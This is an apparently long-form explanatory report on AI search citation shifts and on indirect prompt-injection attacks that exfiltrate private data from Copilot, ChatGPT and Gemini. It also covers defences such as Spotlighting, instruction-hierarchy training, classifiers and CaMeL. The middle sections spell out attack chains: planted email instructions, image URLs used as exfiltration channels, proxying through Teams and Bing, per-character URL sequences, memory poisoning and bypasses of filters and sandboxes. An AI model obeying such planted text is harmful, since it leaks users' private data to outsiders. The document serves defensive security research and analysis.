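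ChatGPT still cites Reddit for some questions. Four days after the capture with 84 uncited threads, Mohanadasan asked it for tips on selling through Whatnot, a live-shopping marketplace. He reports in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* that ChatGPT searched a single Reddit community, which supplied 48 of its 71 results and six of its eight citations. He thinks ChatGPT relied on Reddit here because sellers' practical knowledge is concentrated in that community, whereas many company sites cover the software in the earlier question.

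That result also weakens two other explanations. The search specialist Ryan Jones had noticed that Bing no longer ranked Reddit for ordinary shopping queries, and thought ChatGPT might have lost Reddit as a source as a result. Mohanadasan found no Reddit pages in Bing's results for the Whatnot query either, so ChatGPT must have obtained those 48 threads elsewhere. Jenny Halasz, another specialist, asked whether Reddit was blocking OpenAI's crawlers. But Reddit's restrictions were about two years old by then, and the threads had still reached ChatGPT.

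Licensing doesn't explain the fall in Reddit citations well. Reddit has had a licensing deal with OpenAI since 2024, so a general preference for partners should have helped it. Infobae's *Un análisis revela que ChatGPT cita cada vez menos a Reddit* (2026) reports Ahrefs' figures for all publishers and platforms with such deals. Their share of citations among the 200 most-cited sites rose from 7.5% in March to 15.8% in July, then fell to 12.5% by late September.

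OpenAI may not have made a decision about Reddit. Citations of Reddit had also collapsed in September 2025, around the time Google removed a setting that let outside companies request 100 search results at once. Kevin Indig, a growth adviser, thought this had probably cut OpenAI's suppliers off from the lower-ranked results where Reddit threads often appear. The same thing could have happened again with another supplier.

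Willison found no new instruction about Reddit in ChatGPT's system prompt, but OpenAI could have made the change through training or in the search service. The company didn't respond when Gizmodo asked about the fall.

### The cost to small and new sites

A vendor that relies on reputation to keep out new spam sites will often keep out new, honest shops as well. Neither kind of site has a long history or many links from other sites, and neither is likely to be in the model's training data.

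ChatGPT was already citing fewer sites before August. Search Engine Land reports that the average number of different websites cited per answer fell from 19 to 15 after OpenAI changed the default model in March, based on 400 prompts repeated daily for 14 weeks. Promptwatch's *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3* (2026) shows a decline at the same time across all the ChatGPT models it tracked. Some of the lost sites may have been spam, but the counts don't show which.

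For local questions, a good website may not be enough. When Mohanadasan asked about coffee in Dubai, ChatGPT first looked up cafés in a database of businesses, then ran web searches to check the names it had found. If the Bristol dehumidifier shop isn't in that database, improving its product pages probably won't help. If it is, a search limited to the past 30 days might still leave out a product page that the owner hasn't changed for two months, even though the machine and its price are the same.

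Small sources do better when they know something that larger ones don't, as the Whatnot sellers did. The shop could publish its own noise measurements, for example. But the owner would have trouble telling whether it had worked. After an earlier drop in visits from ChatGPT, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Sending 52% Less Referral Traffic* noted that site owners have even less insight into OpenAI's changes than into Google's or Bing's. They couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake or OpenAI had changed how it chose sources.

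## Hidden instructions in retrieved content and the repair of data leaks

A false Reddit post can lead someone to buy a noisy dehumidifier, but a stranger's text can do more harm when the assistant that retrieves it can also search the user's email. Anyone can email a company, so if its assistant searches its mailboxes, an outsider's words can end up in the same context as private documents. The model may follow an instruction in that email and send some of the private material to the outsider, which security researchers call exfiltration.

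### How an email becomes a leak

Suppose the manager of the Bristol shop uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant that searches an organisation's email, files and chats. An outsider sends her an email that looks like a guide to returns but also contains an instruction for the model. She hasn't opened the email when she asks Copilot about the shop's returns policy.

Four things have to happen before any data leaves. Copilot's search has to retrieve the email, and the model has to treat part of it as an instruction. The model then has to gather private data, from its context or by searching again. Finally, some feature has to send the data to a computer the outsider controls.

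The last step usually involves a web address. When a browser loads an image, it sends the image's address to the server that holds the image, and that server normally logs the address. If the model writes an image address that ends with a customer's password, the password appears in the log, and the manager would see at most a broken picture.

Willison (2025) calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and notes that a dozen products had already had leaks of this kind. Removing any one of the three stops the leak.

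A vendor can therefore break the chain at any step, but the drawbacks differ. Copilot could ignore all email from outside the company, but then it couldn't help the manager answer her customers. Microsoft could train or filter the model so that it doesn't follow instructions in retrieved text, though no vendor has made this reliable. It could let Copilot read only one folder at a time, but that would make Copilot a poor search tool. Users would lose almost nothing if Microsoft blocked pictures from unknown websites, so that's the obvious place to start. *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, a news article reposted on SoylentNews, argues that vendors limit the consequences because they can't secure the boundary between instructions and content.

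An assistant has many ways to contact other computers. It may load images, open pages, save files and run code, and the outsider needs only one of these to work.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a small security company, told Microsoft about a chain of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It published the flaw in June as EchoLeak. *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* (Abdullahi, 2025) gives its number in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711 and its severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Aim called it "zero-click" because the victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question, without opening the email or clicking on anything.

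The fullest account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), by Itay Ravia, who led the research. His team first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. An email about one subject would match only a few questions, so they wrote a long one that covered many workplace subjects. If Copilot's search split it into pieces, each piece could match a different question.

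Microsoft had several protections. A classifier was supposed to stop hidden instructions from reaching the model, but it missed an email that seemed to address a human reader. Another program removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link or an image.

The third protection was a content security policy, a list that a website sends to the browser along with a page. Copilot's policy named the sites from which the browser could load images. If an answer contained an image on the outsider's server, the browser would refuse to load it because the server was not on the list.

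The list had to include Microsoft's own services, some of which would fetch pages from other sites when given an address. Ravia's team found a way to exploit this in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, but it worked only if the victim first accepted an invitation. They then found another in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings product, that required no action by the victim. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams then requested the outsider's address, which contained the private data. The browser didn't block the leak because it never contacted the outsider directly.

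The content security policy therefore wasn't a repair for EchoLeak, although TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes it as one. Ravia reproduces the list as it stood when his team got past it, and it already included Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had fetched. It could also keep Copilot from citing the email, so the user would not see a suspicious source.

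Ravia wants defences to look for what he calls a scope violation, where text from outside an organisation causes the model to use data from inside it. That's a more precise test than asking whether an email seems malicious, but honest emails can fail it. For example, a customer who writes "when will my order arrive?" wants the shop's assistant to look up an internal record. A filter would also have to consider where the answer was going. Ravia's company sells protection of this kind, so he isn't a neutral judge of how well it works.

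Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had updated its products, that customers didn't need to do anything, and that it was adding further defences. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told the magazine that his team had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. He attributed EchoLeak to a basic design flaw in AI agents. If he was right, fixing the Teams route would leave others for attackers to find.

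### Bing as a way out

A year later, another security company, Varonis, got data out of the same product through Bing. In *SearchLeak* (2026), Varonis researcher Dolev Taler reports that the flaw could expose login codes, email messages and meeting details.

In SearchLeak, the instruction was in the address of a link to Microsoft's own website, and the victim had to click the link. Copilot then searched the victim's email as though the victim had asked, and put what it found into the address of an image. The retrieved text was only what the attacker wanted to steal, whereas in EchoLeak it also carried the instruction.

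The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes three linked flaws. First, Copilot ran the instruction in the link. Second, Microsoft's software turned Copilot's output into harmless plain text only after Copilot had finished writing, by which time the browser had already requested the image. Third, Bing was on the list of permitted image sources and would fetch an outside address on request.

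Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and states that Microsoft had already fixed it. It rates the flaw "Critical" but scores it 6.5, which is medium on the standard scale. According to Microsoft's detailed ratings, the score is low because the victim has to click and the attacker can read data but not change or delete anything. Microsoft still gives the possible loss of confidentiality the highest rating.

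Microsoft could have repaired the Bing part in at least two ways. It could have taken Bing off the list, which would have removed any legitimate Bing images from Copilot's answers. Or it could have stopped the Bing function from fetching outside addresses, which would have left the rest of Bing on the list along with any similar function that nobody had found yet.

### ReLeak

Aim Security's new owner, Cato Networks, published the original team's next findings on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three more zero-click chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the team used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts. EchoLeak took specialists months of work, but such automation may make similar flaws easier for both attackers and researchers to find.

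Each chain began with an email and ended with a different Microsoft feature sending the data out.

The first flaw, CVE-2026-124115, again used an image address and Bing. TechRadar mentions Teams instead, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* name Bing, and TechRadar may have confused the new route with EchoLeak's. The Cato team reported its flaws between 29 July and 20 August, eight to eleven weeks after Microsoft's notice about SearchLeak. The team may have used a different Bing function, in which case Microsoft had closed one without checking the others thoroughly enough. Otherwise, the June repair was incomplete.

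In the second chain, CVE-2026-124132, Copilot created a document containing a web address with private data in it. Once the file was in the company's online storage, a background service that inspects new files opened the address. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The leak could happen after the user had closed the chat. The list of permitted image sources did not block the request, because only browsers enforce the list and no browser was involved.

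The third flaw, CVE-2026-78501, involved Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs for tasks such as calculations. These programs run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that Microsoft's documentation described as cut off from the internet. TechRadar reports that the isolation depended partly on settings that a program inside the sandbox could change. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 8.6.

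The team tested the three chains separately. Each worked on its own, so fixing any two would still have left a way to steal the data.

The Cato researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They have a commercial reason to think so, but their findings support them on one point. Microsoft's classifier missed instructions that looked like ordinary business content, as it had in 2025. Repairs of individual leaks have a better record. If the reports that name Bing are correct, the researchers had to find new ways to get data out, which suggests that Microsoft's repair of the leak through Teams still worked.

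### CoSnitch and the consumer version

In January 2026 Varonis published Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot that could take data from a user who clicked on one link. The Hacker News explains in *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) that Copilot's safeguard against leaks applied only to the first request, so a repeated request could succeed. The attacker's server sent further instructions as the attack went on, so an investigator couldn't tell from the original link alone what the attacker had taken.

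That August, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described a second flaw in the consumer version: a link could make Copilot run an attacker's request as soon as the page opened. Copilot could then search the victim's connected accounts, including Gmail and Google Drive, and send the results out through the feature it uses to read and summarise web pages. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-24301, and United Nations University gives its score as 8.8.

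The researchers found part of CoSnitch by asking Copilot why a link couldn't run a request automatically, then repeatedly questioning its explanations. One reply mentioned an undocumented setting that Microsoft had supposedly disabled. Models often invent details about how they work, as Petrovic found with Gemini's search queries, but the researchers checked this reply by trying the setting, and it worked.

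Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, the month before it published Reprompt, so both flaws probably existed at the same time. CoSnitch therefore doesn't show that Microsoft's repair of Reprompt failed. Both attacks exploited the same weakness, which is that a link can carry a request into Copilot.

Varonis also demonstrated an attack that would still work after a vendor blocked the route by which data leaks. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious page, hidden text on the page could add an instruction to the memory Copilot keeps between conversations. Varonis writes that the instruction would persist "forever", but the user could delete it in the settings, though not by changing a password. Blocking new instructions won't remove any that attackers may already have stored, so a vendor fixing a flaw like this has to consider those too.

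### ChatGPT and Gemini

In 2025, OpenAI fixed a flaw that could leak data from ChatGPT, and researchers then bypassed the fix. The security company Radware had found the flaw, called ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's research agent, Deep Research. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent collect personal details from the user's Gmail account, add them to a web address and open that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's network could not block it. OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from adding anything to an address it had been given.

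Radware then found ZombieAgent, a variant that left the addresses unchanged. According to The Hacker News, the attacker supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit and for a space. None of the addresses contained private data, but ChatGPT leaked the data by opening them in an order that spelled it out.

The amount of information that each visit can carry depends on the number of addresses:

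bits per visit = log₂(number of addresses)

One address for each of the 26 letters, the ten digits and a space makes 37 addresses, so each visit carries about 5.2 bits. A six-digit login code takes six visits. An attacker with only two addresses would get one bit per visit and could still obtain the code in 20 visits. So no rule about what an address may contain can close this route. The vendor has to limit which addresses ChatGPT can open, or how many.

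OpenAI's next repair restricted ChatGPT's ability to open links that came from emails. This rule is better because an attacker can choose the links in an email but usually not the ones that users type. But someone who asks ChatGPT to check the booking page linked in a hotel's email may have to open the page themselves.

GeminiJack, which Noma Security published in December 2025, closely resembled EchoLeak but affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant. An outsider could put an instruction in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee's ordinary search retrieved it, Gemini searched the company's other data and placed the results in an image address. Google responded by separating Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related search service, and changing how both services retrieved data. This repair acts at an earlier step of the attack than blocking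 images does.

The Gemini Trifecta was a set of three flaws that Tenable, another security company, had published that September. In one, the instruction came from a server's log, which Gemini could summarise for the server's operators. Outsiders can write in such a log because it records the user agent that each visitor's software supplies. In another, a malicious website could add entries to the user's search history, which Gemini used to personalise its answers. In the third, Gemini's browsing tool could send data out. Google removed clickable links from the log summaries, withdrew the affected personalisation model and restricted the browsing tool.

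In every case below, the model followed an instruction that the user hadn't written. The table lists the last step of each attack because the cases differ most there. A dash in the table isn't evidence that the repair has held.

| Flaw | What brought in the instruction | Last link, where the data got out | What the vendor changed | Related flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Retrieved email | Image request through Teams | Updated Copilot and promised further defences | SearchLeak, ReLeak |
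| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link the user clicked, which led Copilot to retrieve the user's email | Image request through Bing | Fixed the flaw on its servers | ReLeak, again through Bing |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Retrieved email | Bing, generated documents or the code sandbox | Patched each route separately | – |
| CoSnitch, consumer Copilot | Link the user clicked, or a summarised web page | Copilot's web-page reader | Fixed the flaw on its servers | – |
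| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | Retrieved email | Web address with data added to it | Stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses | ZombieAgent |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Content from a connected app | Sequence of ready-made addresses | Restricted links that came from emails | A bypass of Lockdown Mode |
| Gemini Trifecta, Google | Server logs or search history | Links and the browsing tool | Removed links, withdrew a model and restricted browsing | GeminiJack, in another product |
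| GeminiJack, Gemini Enterprise | Shared document, invitation or email | Image request | Separated two products and changed their retrieval | – |

### How long the repairs took

Microsoft took between one and nine months to fix the Copilot flaws whose report and fix dates are both known. Some of these dates are approximate, so the repair times are ranges.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the repair in May, 90 to 150 days later. According to Cato's timeline for ReLeak, Microsoft fixed the code sandbox on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. If Cato reported each flaw between 29 July and 20 August, the repairs took 28 to 50, 83 to 105 and 87 to 109 days respectively. CoSnitch took longest, with 230 to 260 days between Varonis's report in December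 2025 and Microsoft's release of the fix on 18 August 2026. Microsoft's record of SearchLeak doesn't include the date of the report, so its repair time can't be calculated.

Researchers commonly give a vendor 90 days before they publish. By that standard, only the sandbox fix was clearly on time, and the CoSnitch fix was very late. The sandbox may also have been the simplest to fix, since a sandbox is supposed to have no internet connection and Microsoft could block all its outgoing traffic. A background service that inspects documents may have legitimate reasons to open links, so engineers have to find out what depends on that feature before they restrict it.

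These figures leave out the time before anyone reported the flaw, when customers were already exposed. But the fixes were server-side, so they protected every customer at once. The researchers also waited until Microsoft had finished. Cato published ReLeak 18 days after the last repair, and Varonis published CoSnitch on the day of the fix.

A customer who repeats the original attack and fails can't tell whether Microsoft closed the route or a filter now recognises the researchers' wording.

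### Demonstrations and real attacks

All these attacks are demonstrations by researchers, and there is no public evidence that criminals used any of the Copilot flaws. Microsoft told Fortune that it had dealt with EchoLeak before any customers were affected. Its record of SearchLeak lists "No" for exploitation. Varonis had seen no sign of real attacks using CoSnitch, and Cato wasn't aware of any customers affected by ReLeak.

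*EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes the attack in its title as the first "real-world" zero-click attack of its kind. "Real-world" here means that the attack worked against a product in commercial use, not that anyone stole data with it.

This is reassuring only to the extent that somebody would have noticed an attack. Varonis argues that a theft through CoSnitch would look like Copilot opening a web page, which it does routinely. The victim might see nothing unusual, and a company's security software might record only a normal request. Microsoft is more likely to detect an attack because many of the requests pass through its servers. Once it knows how an attack works, it can search any logs it has kept for similar ones. It would be less likely to recognise an attack that used an unreported route.

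The researchers at Cato, Varonis and Radware also have a commercial interest, because their companies sell security products and alarming demonstrations help advertise them. This is a reason for caution about claims such as Varonis' statement that CoSnitch left "no forensic footprint", but there is little reason to doubt that the attacks worked, since the AI vendors changed their products in response.

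### Turning features off

Repairing one exit at a time leaves an assistant with all its other exits. Suppose an assistant has 20 features that can contact an outside computer, and each has a 5% chance of containing an unknown flaw that lets data out. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one exists is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the vendor finds a flaw in one feature and fixes it completely, 19 features remain, and the chance is still 62%. If the vendor switches off ten of the 20 features instead, the chance falls to 40%. The numbers are invented, and real flaws aren't independent, because several features may rely on the same faulty service. But the example shows roughly why a vendor might disable features that have no known flaw.

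OpenAI took this containment approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting it introduced in February 2026 for people and organisations at unusual risk.

At launch, OpenAI's setting limited web browsing to stored copies of pages, to keep requests from reaching an attacker's server. It also turned off Deep Research, agent mode (in which ChatGPT operates websites for the user) and images in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT could no longer download files to analyse, but users could still upload their own. Code that ChatGPT wrote in Canvas, its editing window, couldn't connect to the network.

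Turning off these features would block the live web requests that the attacks in ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent depended on. The ZombieAgent attack had gotten around a rule about what an address could contain, but the contents don't matter if ChatGPT can't make the request.

Lockdown Mode doesn't remove malicious text from ChatGPT's context. A false claim in a stored page or an instruction in an uploaded file can still change an answer. If an administrator allows ChatGPT to use a connected app that can send messages, a hidden instruction might also cause ChatGPT to leak private messages through that app.

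The setting also depends on OpenAI having found every outbound route it meant to block. The security company Check Point reported a bypass, which OpenAI has fixed. Microsoft's code sandbox had the same kind of problem, since it was less isolated than its documentation stated.

Even so, a strict rule makes such mistakes easier to recognise. When ordinary ChatGPT opens a web page, OpenAI has to work out whether the user wanted it to. If browsing is supposed to use only stored copies, any live request is a fault, whatever the reason.

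Most people will probably leave Lockdown Mode off, because it disables some of the features they use ChatGPT for. A lawyer with confidential files might accept that, but the manager in Bristol wants an assistant to compare today's prices and fill in an order form, and would find it much less useful without those features.

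## Stopping the model from obeying retrieved text

Nobody would need to switch features off if the model reliably ignored instructions in strangers' text. The manager in Bristol could let her assistant read a customer's email and then fill in an order form, because the model would use the information in the email without following any instructions in it. No vendor has yet built a model that does this reliably, because of how language models receive text.

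### One sequence of text

When the manager asks Copilot about returns, the model receives Microsoft's instructions, her question and the retrieved emails as a single sequence of tokens, and predicts each new token from the ones before it. Training makes the model more likely to act on some parts of the sequence than on others, but no program enforces the difference. Any sentence in an email can therefore affect what the model does next.

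Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If the shop's website looks up orders by surname and builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor types, a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change the command and perhaps see every customer's orders.

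Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. They send the database a fixed command with a gap in it, and send the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the gap, so it treats the visitor's text as a surname, whatever it contains.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against treating the two attacks as alike. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, had noticed that experienced web developers expected a fix for prompt injection similar to the one for SQL injection. But a language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. If a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the model predicts its answer from the request and the CV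 together, as text. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary program, but he argues that they can't remove the risk from a language model and should limit what it can do. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Copilot would then have no more access to the shop's files than the customer whose email it is reading. That would be safe, but Copilot couldn't look up the customer's order.

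This argument shows that nothing guarantees a model will obey the right person. It doesn't show how often the model will fail, and a defence that failed once in a billion attempts would be good enough for most purposes. So the value of each defence depends on its measured failure rate and how hard the testers tried to break it.

### Marking the retrieved text

The cheapest defence is to show the model which text came from outside. Microsoft researchers call their version Spotlighting. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways of doing it:

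- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the retrieved text.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that "quiet at night" becomes "quiet^at^night".
- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which looks like a string of random letters and digits but which a capable model can read.

In each case, the vendor's instructions describe the marking and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

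Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, it obeyed the instruction about 60% of the time. A plain warning barely helped, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. When the task was to answer questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes while decoding, Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models, which at the time meant GPT-4.

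These attacks were simple and fixed, and none was designed to get past Spotlighting. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) ran a harder test on twelve published defences, with attacks adapted to each one. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated methods that learned from failed attempts and also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Ten of the defences dealt with planted instructions, while the other two were mainly meant to stop users from getting harmful answers.

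AgentDojo is a public set of simulated tasks in which an assistant reads planted instructions while using tools. Its fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time. An adaptive search raised the success rate to more than 95%, and human participants found 265 successful attacks.

Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much computing power an attacker would need. We therefore can't use the 95% to predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve. The result does show that the markings are only one influence on what the model does, and that well-chosen text can outweigh them.

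### Training the model to rank instructions

A vendor can also train the model to weigh instructions by their source, an approach researchers call an instruction hierarchy. The vendor's instructions usually come first, then the user's, and text from a web page or an email has no authority. Because the model learns this ranking from examples, it strongly tends to follow it but isn't guaranteed to.

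*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions planted in retrieved text. Google's researchers created fictional conversations containing private data, such as a passport number, and used automated attacks to find planted instructions that made Gemini send the data out. For each successful attack, they generated a response in which Gemini ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini on these responses.

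In the test, a fictional user asked Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar invitation. The attack counted as successful only if Gemini used a tool to send out the correct passport number. The attacker didn't know the number or the conversation in advance, so the same planted text had to work in hundreds of different conversations. The training examples had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

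The table shows how often the best text from each attack method succeeded. TAP and Actor Critic are automated methods that write in ordinary language, and Beam Search adds random-looking strings of tokens.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
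| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, meaning 47 percentage points. The average understates the risk, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. The training almost eliminated the attacks that used random-looking strings, but TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool.

The researchers admit that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's security if they had tested it only with fixed attacks. When they reused 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger, though. In tests of eight other defences, the adaptive version matched or beat the fixed one in 16 of 24 comparisons, so a careful tester needs to run both.

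The best defense combined the training with a warning, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information. Together they cut TAP's success with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning seems to account for most of the drop, since it had held TAP to 10.8% on the untrained Gemini 2.0. But the warning would get in the way if a user wants the assistant to send a passport number to a hotel. Shi and colleagues also suspect it would work less well against longer attacks than in their simple test, where the attacker needs just one extra action. Their tests didn't include the other protections in Google's products, which should make real attacks harder.

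Meta SecAlign, another model trained to resist planted instructions, obeyed only about 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues raised the rate to 96% with adaptive attacks. Harder tasks can expose the weakness even without an adaptive attack. On the newer tests in *AgentDyn* (2026), Meta SecAlign obeyed 9.0% of attacks, up from 1.9% on AgentDojo, and completed 53.4% of its tasks, down from about 80%.

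Shi and colleagues had attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and did not see robustness rise along with general ability. Some versions that followed instructions better were easier to attack, which makes sense because a model that is better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow planted ones.

### Screening what the search returns

Vendors can add a classifier, a separate program that checks retrieved text for hidden instructions before the model reads it, or checks the model's response afterwards. They don't have to retrain the main model, and they can update the classifier whenever a new attack appears.

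Google tested two versions that used a second model as the checker. One compared Gemini's response with the retrieved text to see whether Gemini had followed instructions in it. The other received only the user's request and Gemini's response, and judged whether the response was plausible. If the Bristol manager asks for a summary and the assistant tries to send an email, the second checker can detect the mismatch without reading the stranger's text. It would have more trouble if she asked the assistant to "deal with" a customer's message, since she might want it to send an email.

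Shi and colleagues found that classifiers worked only moderately well. They also tried a perplexity filter, the kind that had done little against planted false claims. With the filter set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A 1% false alarm rate is also high for a working product, because an assistant that reads 10,000 harmless emails a day would block 100 of them.

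Adaptive attacks got past commercial and open classifiers too. Nasr and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, as the EchoLeak email had. A classifier strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages. However, the automated attacker received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage a real attacker might not have.

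A defence called MELON detects planted instructions by their effect rather than their wording. It runs the model a second time on the same retrieved text, but replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the model tries to take the same action both times, the retrieved text probably caused it. The adaptive attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without using knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time when it used that knowledge.

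Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. David C is warier of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

Marking, training and screening all depend on a model recognising an instruction that it shouldn't follow. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, which they designed on the assumption that retrieved text may fool any model that reads it. The system therefore prevents that model from choosing what to do.

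CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. In his example, a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

The planner is a model that sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program to fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address from it, and send the reminder to that address. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the contents came from an untrusted source.

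Next, the interpreter passes the email to the isolated reader, a second model that has no tools. The reader must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planner and labels it as untrusted because it came from the email.

Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a permission check. The rule for this tool might allow messages only to trusted recipients. If the address belongs to someone the user has already approved, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise, it can block the message or ask the user.

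If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, the reader may try to follow it, but it has no tool for sending files, and the planner wrote its program before the reader opened the email. The reader could still return the stranger's address in place of Bob's. Willison's original design had no defence against that, so the assistant would have sent the reminder to the stranger. CaMeL's permission check covers this gap, because the interpreter tracks where the address came from and can check that it isn't on the approved list.

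Software enforces the separation here, as it does in a parameterised query, so the protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is. It covers the assistant's actions but not its answers, so a planted claim that a dehumidifier is noisy can still end up in a summary.

The design is also poorly suited to agentic search, where each page can shape the next query. CaMeL's planner can include alternative steps in advance, and retrieved text can determine which of them the interpreter takes, but that text can't add new steps. A research assistant that must plan every search before reading a page will miss leads that appear only in the pages. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by eleven researchers who make the same tradeoff and deliberately prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks so that they are more secure.

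### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and still completed a comparable number of tasks. Two later papers report less encouraging task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it completed 18 of 48 (37.5%) with its permission checks on.

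Both tests come from developers of competing systems, who had less reason than CaMeL's designers to find its best settings. One of those systems, SecureClaw, completed 59 of the same 97 tasks. But strict rules about where data may go seem to be part of the problem too. *The LLMbda Calculus* also cites results for TypeGuard, another system with such rules. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without its rules and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7. Some ordinary requests require an assistant to send information from an untrusted source to someone else, and a strict rule will block them regardless of who writes the software.

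A report of zero successful attacks should also give the share of tasks the assistant completed. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks in which a filter that restricted the assistant's tools reduced successful attacks from 4.3% to 0.0%, but also reduced completed tasks from 86.6% to 25.0%. A check on individual actions let 0.5% of attacks succeed but kept task completion at 79.7%, which most bank customers would probably prefer.

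CaMeL also requires more of its users. Someone has to write and update the permission rules, and users who get frequent approval requests may start clicking "yes" without reading them. Because CaMeL checks each action only just before it happens, a long job can fail at the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition that checks the whole plan first and has the planner correct it.

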